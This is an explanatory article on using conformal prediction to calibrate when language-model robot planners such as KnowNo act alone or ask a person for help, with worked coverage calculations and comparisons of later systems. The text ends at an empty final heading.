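# Conformal prediction for robots that plan, forecast and ask for help

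## How conformal prediction turns past errors into a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting an error bound on the output of a predictive model. It uses the model's errors on past cases with known answers to compute a set of answers, or a region of space, that contains the right answer in a new case with a probability the user chooses. Robots use it mainly in two ways. If a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" and two bowls stand on the counter, the robot can compute such a set of possible actions and ask which bowl the person means if the set includes an action for each. If a pedestrian is about to cross its path, the robot can put a disc around the pedestrian's forecast position, large enough to contain the pedestrian with, say, 95% probability, and stay outside the disc.

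Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace conformal prediction to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998, with a forerunner in the "tolerance regions" that Wilks studied in 1941. Split conformal prediction, the variant that roboticists almost always use, dates from 2002.

The bowl example comes from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), whose system, KnowNo, builds on a language-model planner. The planner is a language model that takes a text description of the scene and an instruction, and writes the robot's next step in words or code. Lower-level software turns that step into motion. In KnowNo, the model writes several candidate steps and then assigns each a probability, which may be badly wrong.

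A robot can use the disc in model predictive control (MPC). The controller computes a short sequence of control inputs that minimises a cost while respecting constraints, such as a minimum distance from every person. It executes the first input, takes new measurements and solves the problem again. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, add the radius of the calibrated disc to that minimum distance.

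### From scores to a threshold

Split conformal prediction does not change the trained model. It splits the data into one part for training the model and a calibration set of N cases used only to measure the model's errors.

The user first picks a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that grows as the answer y fits the model's output for the input x less well. For a planner the usual choice is one minus the probability that the model assigns to option y. For a forecaster it is the distance between the forecast and the actual position. The user then computes the score of the true answer in each of the N calibration cases, sorts the scores, and takes as the threshold q̂ the k-th smallest, where

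k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉.

Here ε is the permitted failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new case, the prediction set consists of every answer y whose score s(x, y) is at most q̂.

Suppose a planner's scores on nine calibration cases, in order, are 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.27, 0.35, 0.48, 0.62 and 0.90, and the user accepts ε = 0.2. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.62. An option enters the prediction set if the model gives it a probability of at least 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. If the model gives 0.50 to the plastic bowl, 0.41 to the metal bowl and 0.09 to everything else, both bowls enter the set and the robot asks for help. If it gives 0.75 to the plastic bowl, only that bowl enters and the robot goes ahead. Three options at 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 would leave the set empty. In KnowNo, the robot also asks for help in that case, because it acts alone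 only when the set contains exactly one option.

The same nine numbers could be errors, in metres, in forecasts of a pedestrian's position. The prediction region would then be a disc of radius 0.62 m around the forecast position. A controller that must keep the robot at least 0.5 m from the pedestrian would keep it at least 1.12 m from the forecast position. The robot then keeps the required distance whenever the pedestrian is inside the disc.

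With too few cases, the method keeps its guarantee only by returning a set that contains every possible answer. This happens when k is larger than N, because there is then no k-th smallest score and the threshold becomes infinite. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey for control engineers, gives the minimum as N ≥ (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 cases for ε = 0.05 and 99 for ε = 0.01.

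### Why the coverage holds

Coverage is the probability that the set or region contains the true answer. Counting ranks is enough to prove that coverage is at least 1 − ε.

The guarantee comes from ranking the N calibration scores together with the score of the true answer in the new case. If no two scores are equal and nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the N + 1 ranks, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(N + 1). This happens exactly when the new score is at most q̂, the k-th smallest calibration score, which is also exactly when the prediction set contains the true answer. Coverage is therefore k/(N + 1), or 8/10 in the example. By the choice of k, coverage is at least 1 − ε and exceeds 1 − ε by less than 1/(N + 1). Ties can only increase coverage.

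The count also explains the "+ 1" in the formula. With ten calibration cases and ε = 0.2, the formula without the "+ 1" would give the eighth smallest score, and coverage would be 8/11, or 0.73, which is below the target of 0.8. With the "+ 1", it gives the ninth, and coverage is 9/11, or 0.82.

The argument makes no assumptions about the model or the shape of the distribution. It does assume that nothing distinguishes the new case from the others. Formally, the N + 1 cases must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them in any way leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though these depend on one another. Exchangeability fails when a robot meets a different mix of kitchens or crowds from the one in its calibration set.

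A subtler way to lose the property is to look at the calibration cases before fixing the score function. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of an engineer who has two trained models, keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration set, and then computes the threshold from those same cases. The engineer chose that model because it did well on the calibration cases, an advantage it will not have on the new case, so the guarantee no longer follows.

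Where the premise does hold, experiments agree with the count. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues simulate a robot that must reach two places whose positions it knows only through noisy sensors. The score is the larger of the two sensor errors, and the target coverage is 0.95. Over 500 repetitions, each with a new calibration set and test case, coverage was 0.963, 0.947 and 0.957 for calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 cases. Chance produces deviations of about one percentage point over 500 repetitions, so all three figures are consistent with the theory. Coverage was no worse with the smallest calibration set than with the largest.

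### One calibration set in hand

Those repetitions drew a new calibration set every time, but a team that deploys a robot calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold. The probability 1 − ε is an average over the draws of both the calibration set and the new case, so the guarantee is called marginal. If the calibration set happens to contain mostly easy cases, the threshold will be too low, and the robot will use it for every case it meets afterwards.

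*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) works out how sharing a threshold makes the outcomes of successive cases dependent. In the nine-score example, the first new case falls inside its set with probability 8/10. If it does, the second does so with probability 9/11, because the first success is some evidence that the threshold is high.

Coverage varies from one calibration set to another. Let F(s) be the share of all possible cases whose score is at most s. Once q̂ is fixed, coverage is F(q̂). If the scores are continuous and the cases independent, F turns each calibration score into a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. F(q̂) is then the k-th smallest of N such numbers, which follows the Beta distribution with parameters k and N + 1 − k. For nine scores and ε = 0.2, this is Beta(8, 2). Its average is the intended 0.8, but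 44% of calibration sets give coverage below 0.8 and about 7% give coverage below 0.6.

The spread in coverage shrinks with the square root of N, the number of calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, recommend about 1,000 cases, which typically keeps coverage between 0.88 and 0.92 for a target of 0.90. Marques's table shows that a target of 0.85 needs 330 cases for coverage to fall within five percentage points of the target with 99% probability, and 8,451 to fall within one.

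The alternative to a larger calibration set is a stricter threshold. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, introduced what is here called a calibration-conditional guarantee: coverage reaches the target for the one calibration set in hand, except with a small probability δ that the set was unlucky. To obtain it, the user runs the calibration at a failure rate ε̂ lower than the ε that is really wanted. Ren and colleagues state the rule as

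coverage, given the calibration set ≥ Beta⁻¹(δ; N + 1 − v, v), with v = ⌊(N + 1)ε̂⌋,

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. The right-hand side is the value below which a Beta variable with those two parameters falls with probability δ. The user lowers ε̂ until this value reaches 1 − ε.

KnowNo uses N = 400 and δ = 0.01, and several of its experiments aim for a success rate of 0.85. The largest v that meets this target is 44, so ε̂ must lie between 44/401 and 45/401, or about 0.110 to 0.112. This moves the threshold from the 341st smallest score to the 357th. With v = 44, coverage falls below 0.85 only if at most 43 of 400 random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 exceed 0.85. The binomial probability of that is 0.0084. With v = 45 it would be 0.0125, which exceeds δ.

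There is also a shortcut without Beta tables. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues gives a version that replaces the level 1 − ε by 1 − ε + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)). It is easier to compute and a good deal more cautious, as the comparison for N = 400, δ = 0.01 and a target of 0.85 makes plain:

| Calibration | ε̂ | Threshold | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
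| Marginal | 0.15 | 341st smallest | 0.850 | about 48% |
| Calibration-conditional, Beta formula | 0.11 | 357th smallest | 0.890 | 0.84% |
| Calibration-conditional, square-root formula | 0.074 | 372nd smallest | 0.928 | under 0.01% |

Near-certainty about this one calibration set therefore requires four extra percentage points of coverage on average. The extra coverage makes the prediction sets larger, so the robot asks more questions or takes wider detours. More data reduces the extra coverage needed, and with 4,000 cases ε̂ could rise to about 0.137.

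Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the stronger guarantee for independent draws from one distribution. They warn that exchangeability alone is not enough, because the distribution of calibration scores may then not converge to the true one as N grows.

### What coverage does not include

A prediction set can have the promised coverage and still be useless. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the sets still have the promised coverage, but only because each contains a random selection of answers large enough to include the right one often enough. A planner that knows nothing about bowls would ask for help with nearly everything, and a poor forecaster would produce discs so wide that the robot has nowhere to go. Calibration measures the model's errors but does not reduce them, and the size of the sets depends on the model and the score. If a forecaster's score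 is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, every disc is the same size. Dividing that distance by the model's estimate of its uncertainty makes the discs small in easy scenes and large in hard ones.

The coverage guarantee also doesn't apply separately to each kind of case. Suppose that 90% of instructions are clear and 10% are vague, and that the prediction set contains the right action for every clear instruction but for no vague one. Coverage is 0.90, as specified, but the robot fails on every vague instruction. For a robot that asks for help, coverage matters especially in the cases where it acts alone. Suppose that ε = 0.15, the robot acts alone in 40% of cases, and all the misses fall in those cases. Then 37.5% of its unaided actions are wrong, although overall coverage is still 0.85. This is the worst possible arrangement, and a decent planner should do better, but confirming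 that requires measuring the error rate of unaided actions separately. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking coverage by group and by the size of the prediction set.

The remedy for a few groups that the robot can recognise before it acts is to compute a separate threshold for each group from that group's own calibration cases. Each group then needs enough cases, at least 19 for ε = 0.05 and far more for a calibration-conditional guarantee. This approach cannot be extended to every individual situation. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the input varies continuously, as positions and camera images more or less do, any method with coverage of 1 − ε at every single input, whatever the distribution, must be nearly useless. When the answer is a number, such a method has to return an interval of infinite length with probability at least 1 − ε.

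## The task-success guarantee of a robot that asks for help

Coverage is a property of a set of options, but the person who gave the instruction wants the robot to complete a task, such as putting a bowl in the microwave. When the prediction set contains more than one option, KnowNo has the robot ask that person to pick from it. Under five premises, coverage of at least 1 − ε then guarantees a task-completion rate of at least 1 − ε.

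### From an instruction to an action or a question

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on several robots, including a mobile arm in an office kitchen. The planner's prompt contains a list of the objects on the counter, the instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes. Suppose the counter holds a Coke, a bottled tea and a Pepsi, and the instruction is "Put the Coke in the drawer please", but there are two drawers. The language model first writes four candidate actions, including putting the Coke in the top drawer and putting it in the bottom drawer. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E. It then asks the model for the correct letter and records the probability the model assigns to each one. These probabilities serve as confidence scores, though they can depend on the letter as well as on the action it labels.

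KnowNo then applies the calibrated threshold. Unless exactly one action remains, the robot asks the person to choose from the remaining options, usually with a plain question such as which drawer to use. The person picks the right option if it is among them and stops the robot if it is not. If the right answer is "an option not listed here", the person supplies the missing action.

The fifth option is needed because the model sometimes writes four wrong actions, and then no threshold could put a right one in the set. Adding it ensures that one of the five is always right, but the person may have to do the planning. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) describes this problem for a single language model planning for a whole team of robots. As the team grew, the model had more difficulty proposing valid joint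 actions, and its plans often ended in "other option, not listed". The paper's own planner lets the robots choose one after another from a fixed list of actions.

### The proposition and its five premises

In KnowNo's theory, a task consists of an environment, an instruction and a goal, and the instruction may only partly specify the goal. In the Coke task, the experimenters randomly chose the top or bottom drawer as the goal, and the instruction did not mention which. For tasks in which the planner chooses once, the single-step proposition guarantees that, with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the robot completes at least a fraction 1 − ε of new tasks.

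The 2026 survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes this guarantee as marginal. That is correct for the basic version, but Ren and colleagues state the calibration-conditional version.

The proof sorts new tasks into three cases. If the set contains the right option and nothing else, the robot executes it. If the set contains the right option along with others, the person picks it and the robot executes it. If the set does not contain the right option, the proof counts the task as a failure, and by the coverage guarantee this happens in at most a share ε of tasks. All the rest succeed, provided that these premises hold:

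1. The new task comes from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, independently of them. The bound on the third case depends on this, since it is the coverage guarantee itself.
2. The calibration labels are right. The threshold comes from the scores of the options that a labeller marked as correct. If the labeller marked the wrong ones, the bound on the third case still holds for whatever that labeller would have marked, which may not be what the user wants.
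3. The person picks the right option whenever the set contains it. Only the second case uses this premise, and people do make mistakes here.
4. The text description of the scene is accurate. The first two cases use it to get from an option that is right on paper to an action that is right on the actual counter. If the object detector reports the metal bowl as plastic, the robot may choose correctly from the text and still ruin the microwave.
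5. The robot can carry out the chosen action. The first two cases end with the robot executing the right option, and this premise turns that into a completed task.

Calibration offers no protection when any of the last three premises fails. The calibration set consists only of texts and labels, without anyone answering a question or an arm moving, so a clumsy gripper or a distracted user does not change the threshold. Labeling is fairly quick, and Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half for 400 single-step examples.

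The third case also includes two very different failures. In one, every option the robot offers is wrong and the person stops it, which wastes some time. In the other, the set holds a single wrong option and the robot executes it without asking. The permitted failure rate ε limits only their combined rate.

Some instructions have several right answers. If someone asks for a cola, either the Coke or the Pepsi will do. The labeller marks both, and the calibration uses whichever the model scored higher. Because the same rule applies to every case, the cases remain independent draws from one distribution, and the prediction set contains at least one acceptable option with the guaranteed probability. Multi-step tasks need a different calibration score because an early action changes the planner's later inputs.

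### Three kinds of ambiguity on a simulated table

Ren and colleagues ran their main experiments in 2023 with PaLM-2L, a Google language model from that year. In the first, a simulated arm rearranged three blocks and three bowls of different colours. The instructions were ambiguous in a different way in each of three settings. In the attribute setting, the user might call a bowl a "receptacle". In the numeric setting, the user asked for "a few" blocks but meant two or three. In the spatial setting, the user asked for a block "next to" a bowl but had a particular side in mind. The target success rate was 0.85, and each method had 200 trials per setting.

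Of the methods compared, KnowNo stayed closest to the target overall. Over 200 trials, chance alone produces deviations of about 2.5 percentage points. The most instructive comparison is with Simple Set, which uses the same probabilities but treats them as accurate, adding options from the most probable downwards until their probabilities sum to 1 − ε. It did not reach the target consistently, and neither did methods that asked the model in words whether it was certain or which options might be correct. Asking which options might be correct led to only 35% success in the spatial setting.

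KnowNo kept to its target by asking very different numbers of questions:

| Ambiguity | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 1.18 | 18% |
| Numeric | 2.17 | 79% |
| Spatial | 2.23 | 69% |

The method should behave this way, because "receptacle" is easy to interpret on a table with bowls and blocks, whereas nobody can infer from "next to" which of four sides the user prefers.

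### Plan success and task success in the kitchen

The kitchen experiment used a real robot and a wider mix of instructions. Some were clear ("Bring me a Coke"), some had several right answers, some didn't specify the drawer, and some were dangerous if misunderstood, such as an instruction to put a bowl on the stove. The target was again 0.85. Ren and colleagues set Simple Set's threshold to match KnowNo's plan success in simulation, which makes the help rates comparable. They also tested two more language models without the hardware.

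| Method | Language model | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | PaLM-2L | 0.87 | 0.76 | 2.22 | 0.67 |
| Simple Set | PaLM-2L | 0.87 | 0.75 | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| No help | PaLM-2L | 0.62 | 0.51 | – | 0 |
| KnowNo | PaLM-2L, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | – | 1.86 | 0.67 |
| KnowNo | GPT-3.5 | 0.87 | – | 2.50 | 0.86 |

Plan success is the share of tasks in which the robot chose a right action, with or without help. Task success is the share in which it also carried the action out. Plan success met the target, but task success missed it by nine points because the robot's motions succeeded only about 86% of the time, which violated the fifth premise. Multiplying the plan success rate of 0.87 by 0.86 gives 0.75, close to the observed task success rate of 0.76. On the simulated table the motions never failed, so the two rates were the same.

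Stricter calibration could hardly have made up the difference. If motions succeed 86% of the time and fail independently of plans, a task success rate of 0.85 requires a plan success rate of 0.85/0.86, or 0.988. That is almost exactly the highest rate that can be guaranteed from 400 calibration cases at δ = 0.01, and only if the threshold is the largest of the 400 scores. The robot would then ask for help on far more tasks. If motions succeeded less than 85% of the time, no planner threshold would be enough.

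Compared with the row without help, asking questions raised plan success from 0.62 to 0.87, so roughly 25 tasks in 100 went right because the robot asked. It asked in 67 tasks in 100, so in at least 29 of them its first choice was already right. Many of those questions may still have been sensible, because a correct first choice is luck when the instruction doesn't specify which drawer to use. Ren and colleagues also show a case where the robot didn't ask about an ambiguous instruction. It was told to put the soda in the drawer, and KnowNo's set held only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer. The user happened to mean that, so the trial counted as a success. Ren and colleagues attribute the single-option set to the model's bias towards top drawers.

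### What later systems report

Two groups have since included the robot's own motions in the calibration. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) replaces the planner's written options with motions the robot could carry out. A learned policy proposes ten motions, a second model predicts what the cameras would see after each, and a vision-language model describes each outcome in a sentence. The robot then chooses among these descriptions and "none of the above". If several outcomes remain, it asks a question, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to steer the arm.

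The method reached its target coverage of 0.85 on one simulated and two real tasks, with 80 calibration cases and 40 test cases. On the real task of putting a cup into the right bin, the robot also succeeded 85% of the time when the instruction was clear. With 40 test cases, the margin of error is five or six points either way. The fifth premise also remains in a different form, since the guarantee now assumes that the descriptions match what the motions would do.

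Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, go further by calibrating on whole-task outcomes. Their robot runs on a vision-language-action model, a learned policy that maps camera images and an instruction directly to motions. A small added network estimates how far each proposed motion is from what an expert would do, and the expert takes over when the estimate exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, they run the robot on every calibration task at each of several candidate values and count the failed tasks. A candidate passes if the probability of seeing so few failures would be at most δ at a true failure rate of ε. With 200 calibration tasks, ε = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and a single candidate, the robot could fail at most 30 tasks. With K candidates, each has to pass at the stricter level δ/K. They use the passing candidate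 with the lowest help rate.

A failed task counts as failed whatever the cause, so this guarantee doesn't require a faultless expert, an accurate scene description or reliable motions. It does require new tasks that resemble the calibration tasks, a correct record of which tasks succeeded, and many runs of the robot. Liu and colleagues did these runs in simulation, with another trained policy as the expert. They met the target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task suite, and reached 78.9% against a target of 80% in the twelfth. The targets were modest, from 35% to 80%, and the expert took over in 14% to 66% of steps.

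*CPNav* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses KnowNo's calibration but gives the robot no person to ask for help. The robot searches an unfamiliar building for an object such as a bed, while GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, scores the possible directions. The robot takes the highest-scoring direction in the calibrated set and backtracks if the set is empty. In simulation, the calibration guarantees that a correct route stays among the permitted ones with probability 0.7. It does not guarantee that the robot finds the object, because KnowNo's proof assumes that a person picks the right direction when several remain. Calibration did raise the robot's success rate by 6% and 12% in relative terms on two sets of simulated buildings.

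KnowNo, the original scheme, still asks for help often when it uses a newer language model. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) reran it with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen tasks that put more weight on safety. With a target success rate of 85%, it succeeded on 84.5% of tasks, a difference small enough to be chance, and asked for help on 77.5%. "Success" in this study means that the prediction set contained what the user wanted, so the rate measures coverage and doesn't include whether the robot carried out the motions correctly.

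They also measured how often the robot was wrong when it acted without asking, which neither rate shows. Although KnowNo had an 85% guarantee, the robot was wrong 35.3% of the time when it acted alone, close to the worst case of 37.5% in the previous section's arithmetic example. It acted alone in under a quarter of tasks, so these errors occurred in about 8% of all tasks.

Their own method retrieves worked examples of reasoning about similar instructions before the model scores its options. With conformal calibration, it reached 87.5% success with a help rate of 63.0%, and 21.6% of its unaided actions were wrong. When they dropped the calibration and had the model list the valid options, success rose to 96.5%, the help rate rose to 67.5%, and only 3.8% of unaided actions were wrong. The uncalibrated version did much better on these tasks, but it offers no way to set the failure rate in advance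 and no guarantee of doing as well with another model or in another kitchen.

### A planner that always asks

The guarantee holds even for an uninformative planner that always gives each of the five options a probability of 0.2. Every calibration case then has a nonconformity score of 0.8, so the threshold is 0.8 and the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.2, which is all of them. The robot therefore always asks, the person always picks the right option, and the robot completes every task. All five premises hold, although the person makes every decision.

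A planner can meet its coverage target by asking for help at every step. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, tested Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, on a simulated robot that moves through a grid and picks up objects. The robot has six possible actions, and the target coverage was 95%. Without further training, the model was confidently wrong so often that its prediction sets contained all six actions at every step, so the robot always asked for help and coverage was 100%. After training that penalised sets with more than one action, the robot asked at 9.7% of steps and completed half of its missions without asking. Coverage fell slightly, to 98.7%, even though the planner had become more useful.

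A success rate therefore means little without the help rate. In the kitchen, KnowNo had a plan success rate of 0.87 with both PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5, but its help rate was 0.67 with PaLM-2L and 0.86 with GPT-3.5, which shows that GPT-3.5 was the weaker planner. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, compare planners by plotting the success rate against the help rate over a range of thresholds. They used GPT-4 on KnowNo's tasks and multiplied each option's probability by an estimate of whether the action is possible and safe in the scene. On a real robot, this cut the help rate by more than a third at a success rate of 70%.

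Even both rates together do not measure whether the robot asked at the right moments. Liu and colleagues tested this by comparing their method with a version in which the expert took over at random steps. With one of their three models, the expert took over in 49% of steps in both versions. The robot succeeded in 62.8% of tasks on its own, in 65.5% with random help and in 72.0% with help at the steps that their method selected. The rates also do not measure whether the question was a good one. Liang and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to fetch a soda and offers the user Coke, Sprite or an apple. The robot is right to ask, and the set contains the right answer, but it should not include the apple, which is not a soda.

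### Whether the robot asks as little as it can

Ren and colleagues also claim in the same proposition that KnowNo minimizes human help. Specifically, no other rule with the same coverage has a smaller average set size, provided that the model's scores equal the true conditional probabilities. This means that options scored at 70%, for example, are right 70% of the time, and that the scores reflect everything the input reveals about the right answer.

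The claim goes back to a theorem by Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman. Adding an option to a situation's set makes that set larger by one and raises coverage in proportion to the probability that the option is right. To reach the target coverage with the smallest sets on average, the robot should therefore add the most probable options first, whichever situation they belong to, until coverage reaches the target. This is the same as applying one probability threshold in every situation.

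If the scores are not the true probabilities, the coverage guarantee still holds, but the minimum is no longer guaranteed. Ren and colleagues suggest that the scores of large language models may be close to the true probabilities. In their own test, however, GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E regardless of what they stood for, so its scores were far from the true probabilities.

A more basic difficulty is that smaller prediction sets don't always mean fewer questions. Suppose two kinds of instruction are equally common and the planner's probabilities are exactly right. For the first kind, the planner assigns probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 to two options. For the second, it assigns 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to three options. The target is 0.85.

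| Rule | Options shown, first kind | Options shown, second kind | Coverage | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, at 0.30 | 2 | 2 | 0.875 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Simple Set | 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 100% |
| Act alone on the first kind | 1 | 3 | 0.85 | 2.0 | 50% |

The single threshold produces smaller sets than Simple Set. But the third rule also meets the target, with the same average set size and half the questions, because a third option adds no extra question once the robot is already asking. The smallest average set size therefore does not guarantee the least human intervention, although Liang and colleagues read the theorem as suggesting that it does for robots with this calibration. Likewise, in the kitchen results, the instruction-tuned PaLM-2L reduced the average set from 2.22 options to 1.86, mostly because fewer sets had three or four options, but the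 help rate stayed at 0.67. Ren and colleagues list directly minimising the number of questions as future work.

A robot that asks fewer questions is not necessarily better either. In the example, the single threshold leaves out the right option in 12.5% of tasks, but in all of these the person sees two wrong options and stops the robot. When the third rule fails, which happens in 15% of tasks, the robot has already done the wrong thing.

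## Where a language-model planner's confidence scores come from

As long as the score function stays the same for all cases, a bad one makes the robot ask more questions but does not reduce coverage. How many more it asks depends on how the system turns a language model's output into a number for each possible action.

### The probability of a whole sentence

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. The probability of a sentence y with n tokens is the product

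p(y) = p(σ₁) × p(σ₂ | σ₁) × … × p(σₙ | σ₁, …, σₙ₋₁).

The score is a product of token probabilities, each below 1, so long sentences score lower than short ones. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token action scores 0.59 and a twelve-token action scores 0.28. The same action can also be worded in many ways, such as "open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" or "put the sponge in the top drawer after opening it". The probability is split among these wordings, so an action may score low only because there are many ways to describe it.

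KnowNo's multiple-choice format avoids both problems, because the list fixes the wording of each action and the score is the probability of a single token, the option's letter. Ren and colleagues compared this score with two sentence-level scores on their simulated table, at a target of 0.85. The two were the product above and perplexity, which averages over the tokens to correct for length.

| Ambiguity | Variance in option length | Help rate, letter | Help rate, sentence | Help rate, perplexity |
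|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 1.52 | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| Spatial | 2.81 | 69% | 82% | 88% |
| Numeric | 8.51 | 79% | 100% | 100% |

In the numeric setting, where the options differed most in length, the average prediction set grew from 2.17 options to 4.06 out of five. But perplexity, which adjusts for length, did no better than the raw product, so length can't be the whole explanation. Ren and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format also produces more accurate confidence scores. Correcting for length also wouldn't solve the problem that the same option can be worded in many ways.

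### What letter bias costs

Multiple-choice prompts can introduce their own bias; GPT-3.5, for example, favors the letters D and E over A and B. KnowNo shuffles the options, so no action benefits systematically, but the bias still adds noise to the scores.

Suppose a model without letter bias would give the right action a score of 0.80 and each of four wrong actions 0.05. If letter bias triples the weight of D and E and cuts the weight of A and B to a third, the right action scores 0.91 when it is labelled D or E and 0.42 when it is labelled A or B. It is labelled A or B in two-fifths of calibration cases. With ε set to 0.15, the robot may miss the right action in only 15% of cases, so the threshold has to admit options that score 0.42. Wrong actions labelled D or E then also enter the prediction set more easily.

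This helps to explain why GPT-3.5 had a higher help rate in the kitchen tasks (0.86) than the instruction-tuned PaLM-2L (0.67) at similar plan success, though the two models also differ in other ways.

### Models that give no token probabilities

Many proprietary models return only text, as Derner (2026) notes in *CATWAY*, a study of when robots should execute, question or refuse an instruction. The robot's designer then has to build a score from the text. The main possibilities, with the letter probability for comparison, are these:

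| Source of the score | Score of action y | Model calls per decision | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probability | 1 − probability of y's letter | 1 | Letter bias |
| Repeated samples | 1 − share of m samples that give y | m, often 10 to 30 | Ties; right action never appears |
| Agreement between prompts | 1 − share of m prompts that give y | m | Same, though the prompts vary more |
| Stated confidence | 1 − probability the model states for y | 1 | Round numbers; weak response to difficulty |
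| Second model as judge | 1 − judge's rating of y | At least 1 extra | Judge makes the planner's mistakes |

The counts leave out the call that writes the list of options.

Conformal prediction needs only the order of the scores, and 20 or 30 samples give a rough order. Estimating the probabilities precisely would take many more samples. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) calculate in *API Is Enough* that estimating a probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes (1.96/(2 × 0.01))² = 9,604 samples.

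The order is rough because 20 samples allow only 21 different frequencies. Many actions tie, and the threshold has to admit or exclude all the tied ones together. Su and colleagues break ties with the score

−F + λ₁H − λ₂S,

where F is the answer's frequency, H measures how much the samples disagree (0 if they are all the same, 1 if they are all different), and S is the answer's similarity in meaning to the most frequent answer. They tune the weights λ₁ and λ₂ on separate validation cases. On trivia questions with ε = 0.2, frequency alone produced sets of nearly 6.5 answers on average, and the full score cut this to 4.27.

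Another comparison used Llama-2-13B, a Meta model whose token probabilities are available. The full score gave sets averaging 2.19 answers, compared with 2.25 for a standard score based on those probabilities. On questions that people had typed into a search engine, at ε = 0.35, the full score did worse, averaging 5.33 answers compared with 4.61. Sampling can evidently compete with token probabilities, at least on short factual questions, though neither experiment involved a robot.

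Ties can also stop a robot from acting at all. Derner's system, which does not use conformal prediction, estimates the probability that an instruction is clear and compares the expected costs of executing, asking and refusing. With Derner's costs, the robot should execute only if this probability exceeds 5/6 when the instruction might otherwise be ambiguous, or 18/19 when it might otherwise be unsafe. Ten samples are often unanimous, and calibration gives all the unanimous votes for "clear" the same probability. For two of six model configurations, a system that used only the vote never executed a clear instruction. Derner added an eleventh call, in which the model rates ambiguity, infeasibility and risk on graded scales. On a smart-home benchmark, this cut the average cost per instruction from 0.49 to 0.13 for one of those configurations and to 0.09 for the other.

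### When the right action never appears

Suppose a planner has five fixed options, 400 calibration tasks, 20 samples per task and ε = 0.15. If the right action appears in none of a task's samples, its frequency is 0 and its score is 1, the highest possible. The marginal threshold is the 341st smallest score. If the right action is missing from the samples in 60 tasks, only 340 scores are below 1, so the threshold is 1 and every prediction set contains all five options. The robot then asks for help on every task, even when the instruction is clear. The calibration-conditional threshold is the 357th smallest score, so 44 such tasks are enough to cause this.

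Sampling can miss the right action even if the model assigns it some probability. An action with a probability of 5% is absent from a set of 20 samples 36% of the time, and one with a probability of 10% is absent 12% of the time. Token probabilities would still distinguish an action at 5% from one at 0.1%, whereas sampling will often give both a frequency of zero.

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a method called Ensemble Set, which asked the model the same question with 20 prompts, each containing a different random selection of worked examples. An answer's confidence score was the share of prompts that produced it. Ensemble Set did well at lenient success targets, although it took 20 times the computing time. In some scenes, none of the 20 prompts produced the right option, so beyond a certain point asking for more help no longer raised the success rate. Ensemble Set had no conformal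 threshold, which would have made the robot respond to the missing options by asking for help more often instead of failing more often.

If the planner writes its actions freely, a set that includes every option must also include actions the planner has not written down. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) groups these under one label, "everything else", which serves the same purpose as KnowNo's "an option not listed here". The paper estimates the label's probability with the Good–Turing rule, which divides the number of answers that appeared exactly once by the number of samples. If three answers each appeared exactly once in 20 samples, the estimate is 3/20. A sampled answer scores 1 minus its estimated probability, and "everything else" scores 2 minus its own, so it enters a set only after every sampled answer.

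They also take more samples where another one is likely to reveal something new. On school mathematics problems with a 95% target, their sets included "everything else" 16% of the time, compared with 70% and 61% for two earlier methods that used the same average number of samples. A robot with such a set would have to ask an open question such as "What should I do?", which takes more effort to answer than choosing from a list.

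Better scoring of the sampled answers doesn't solve this. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) computes scores from a model's internal representations instead of its output, but the candidates still come from a finite number of samples.

### Confidence in words and after reasoning

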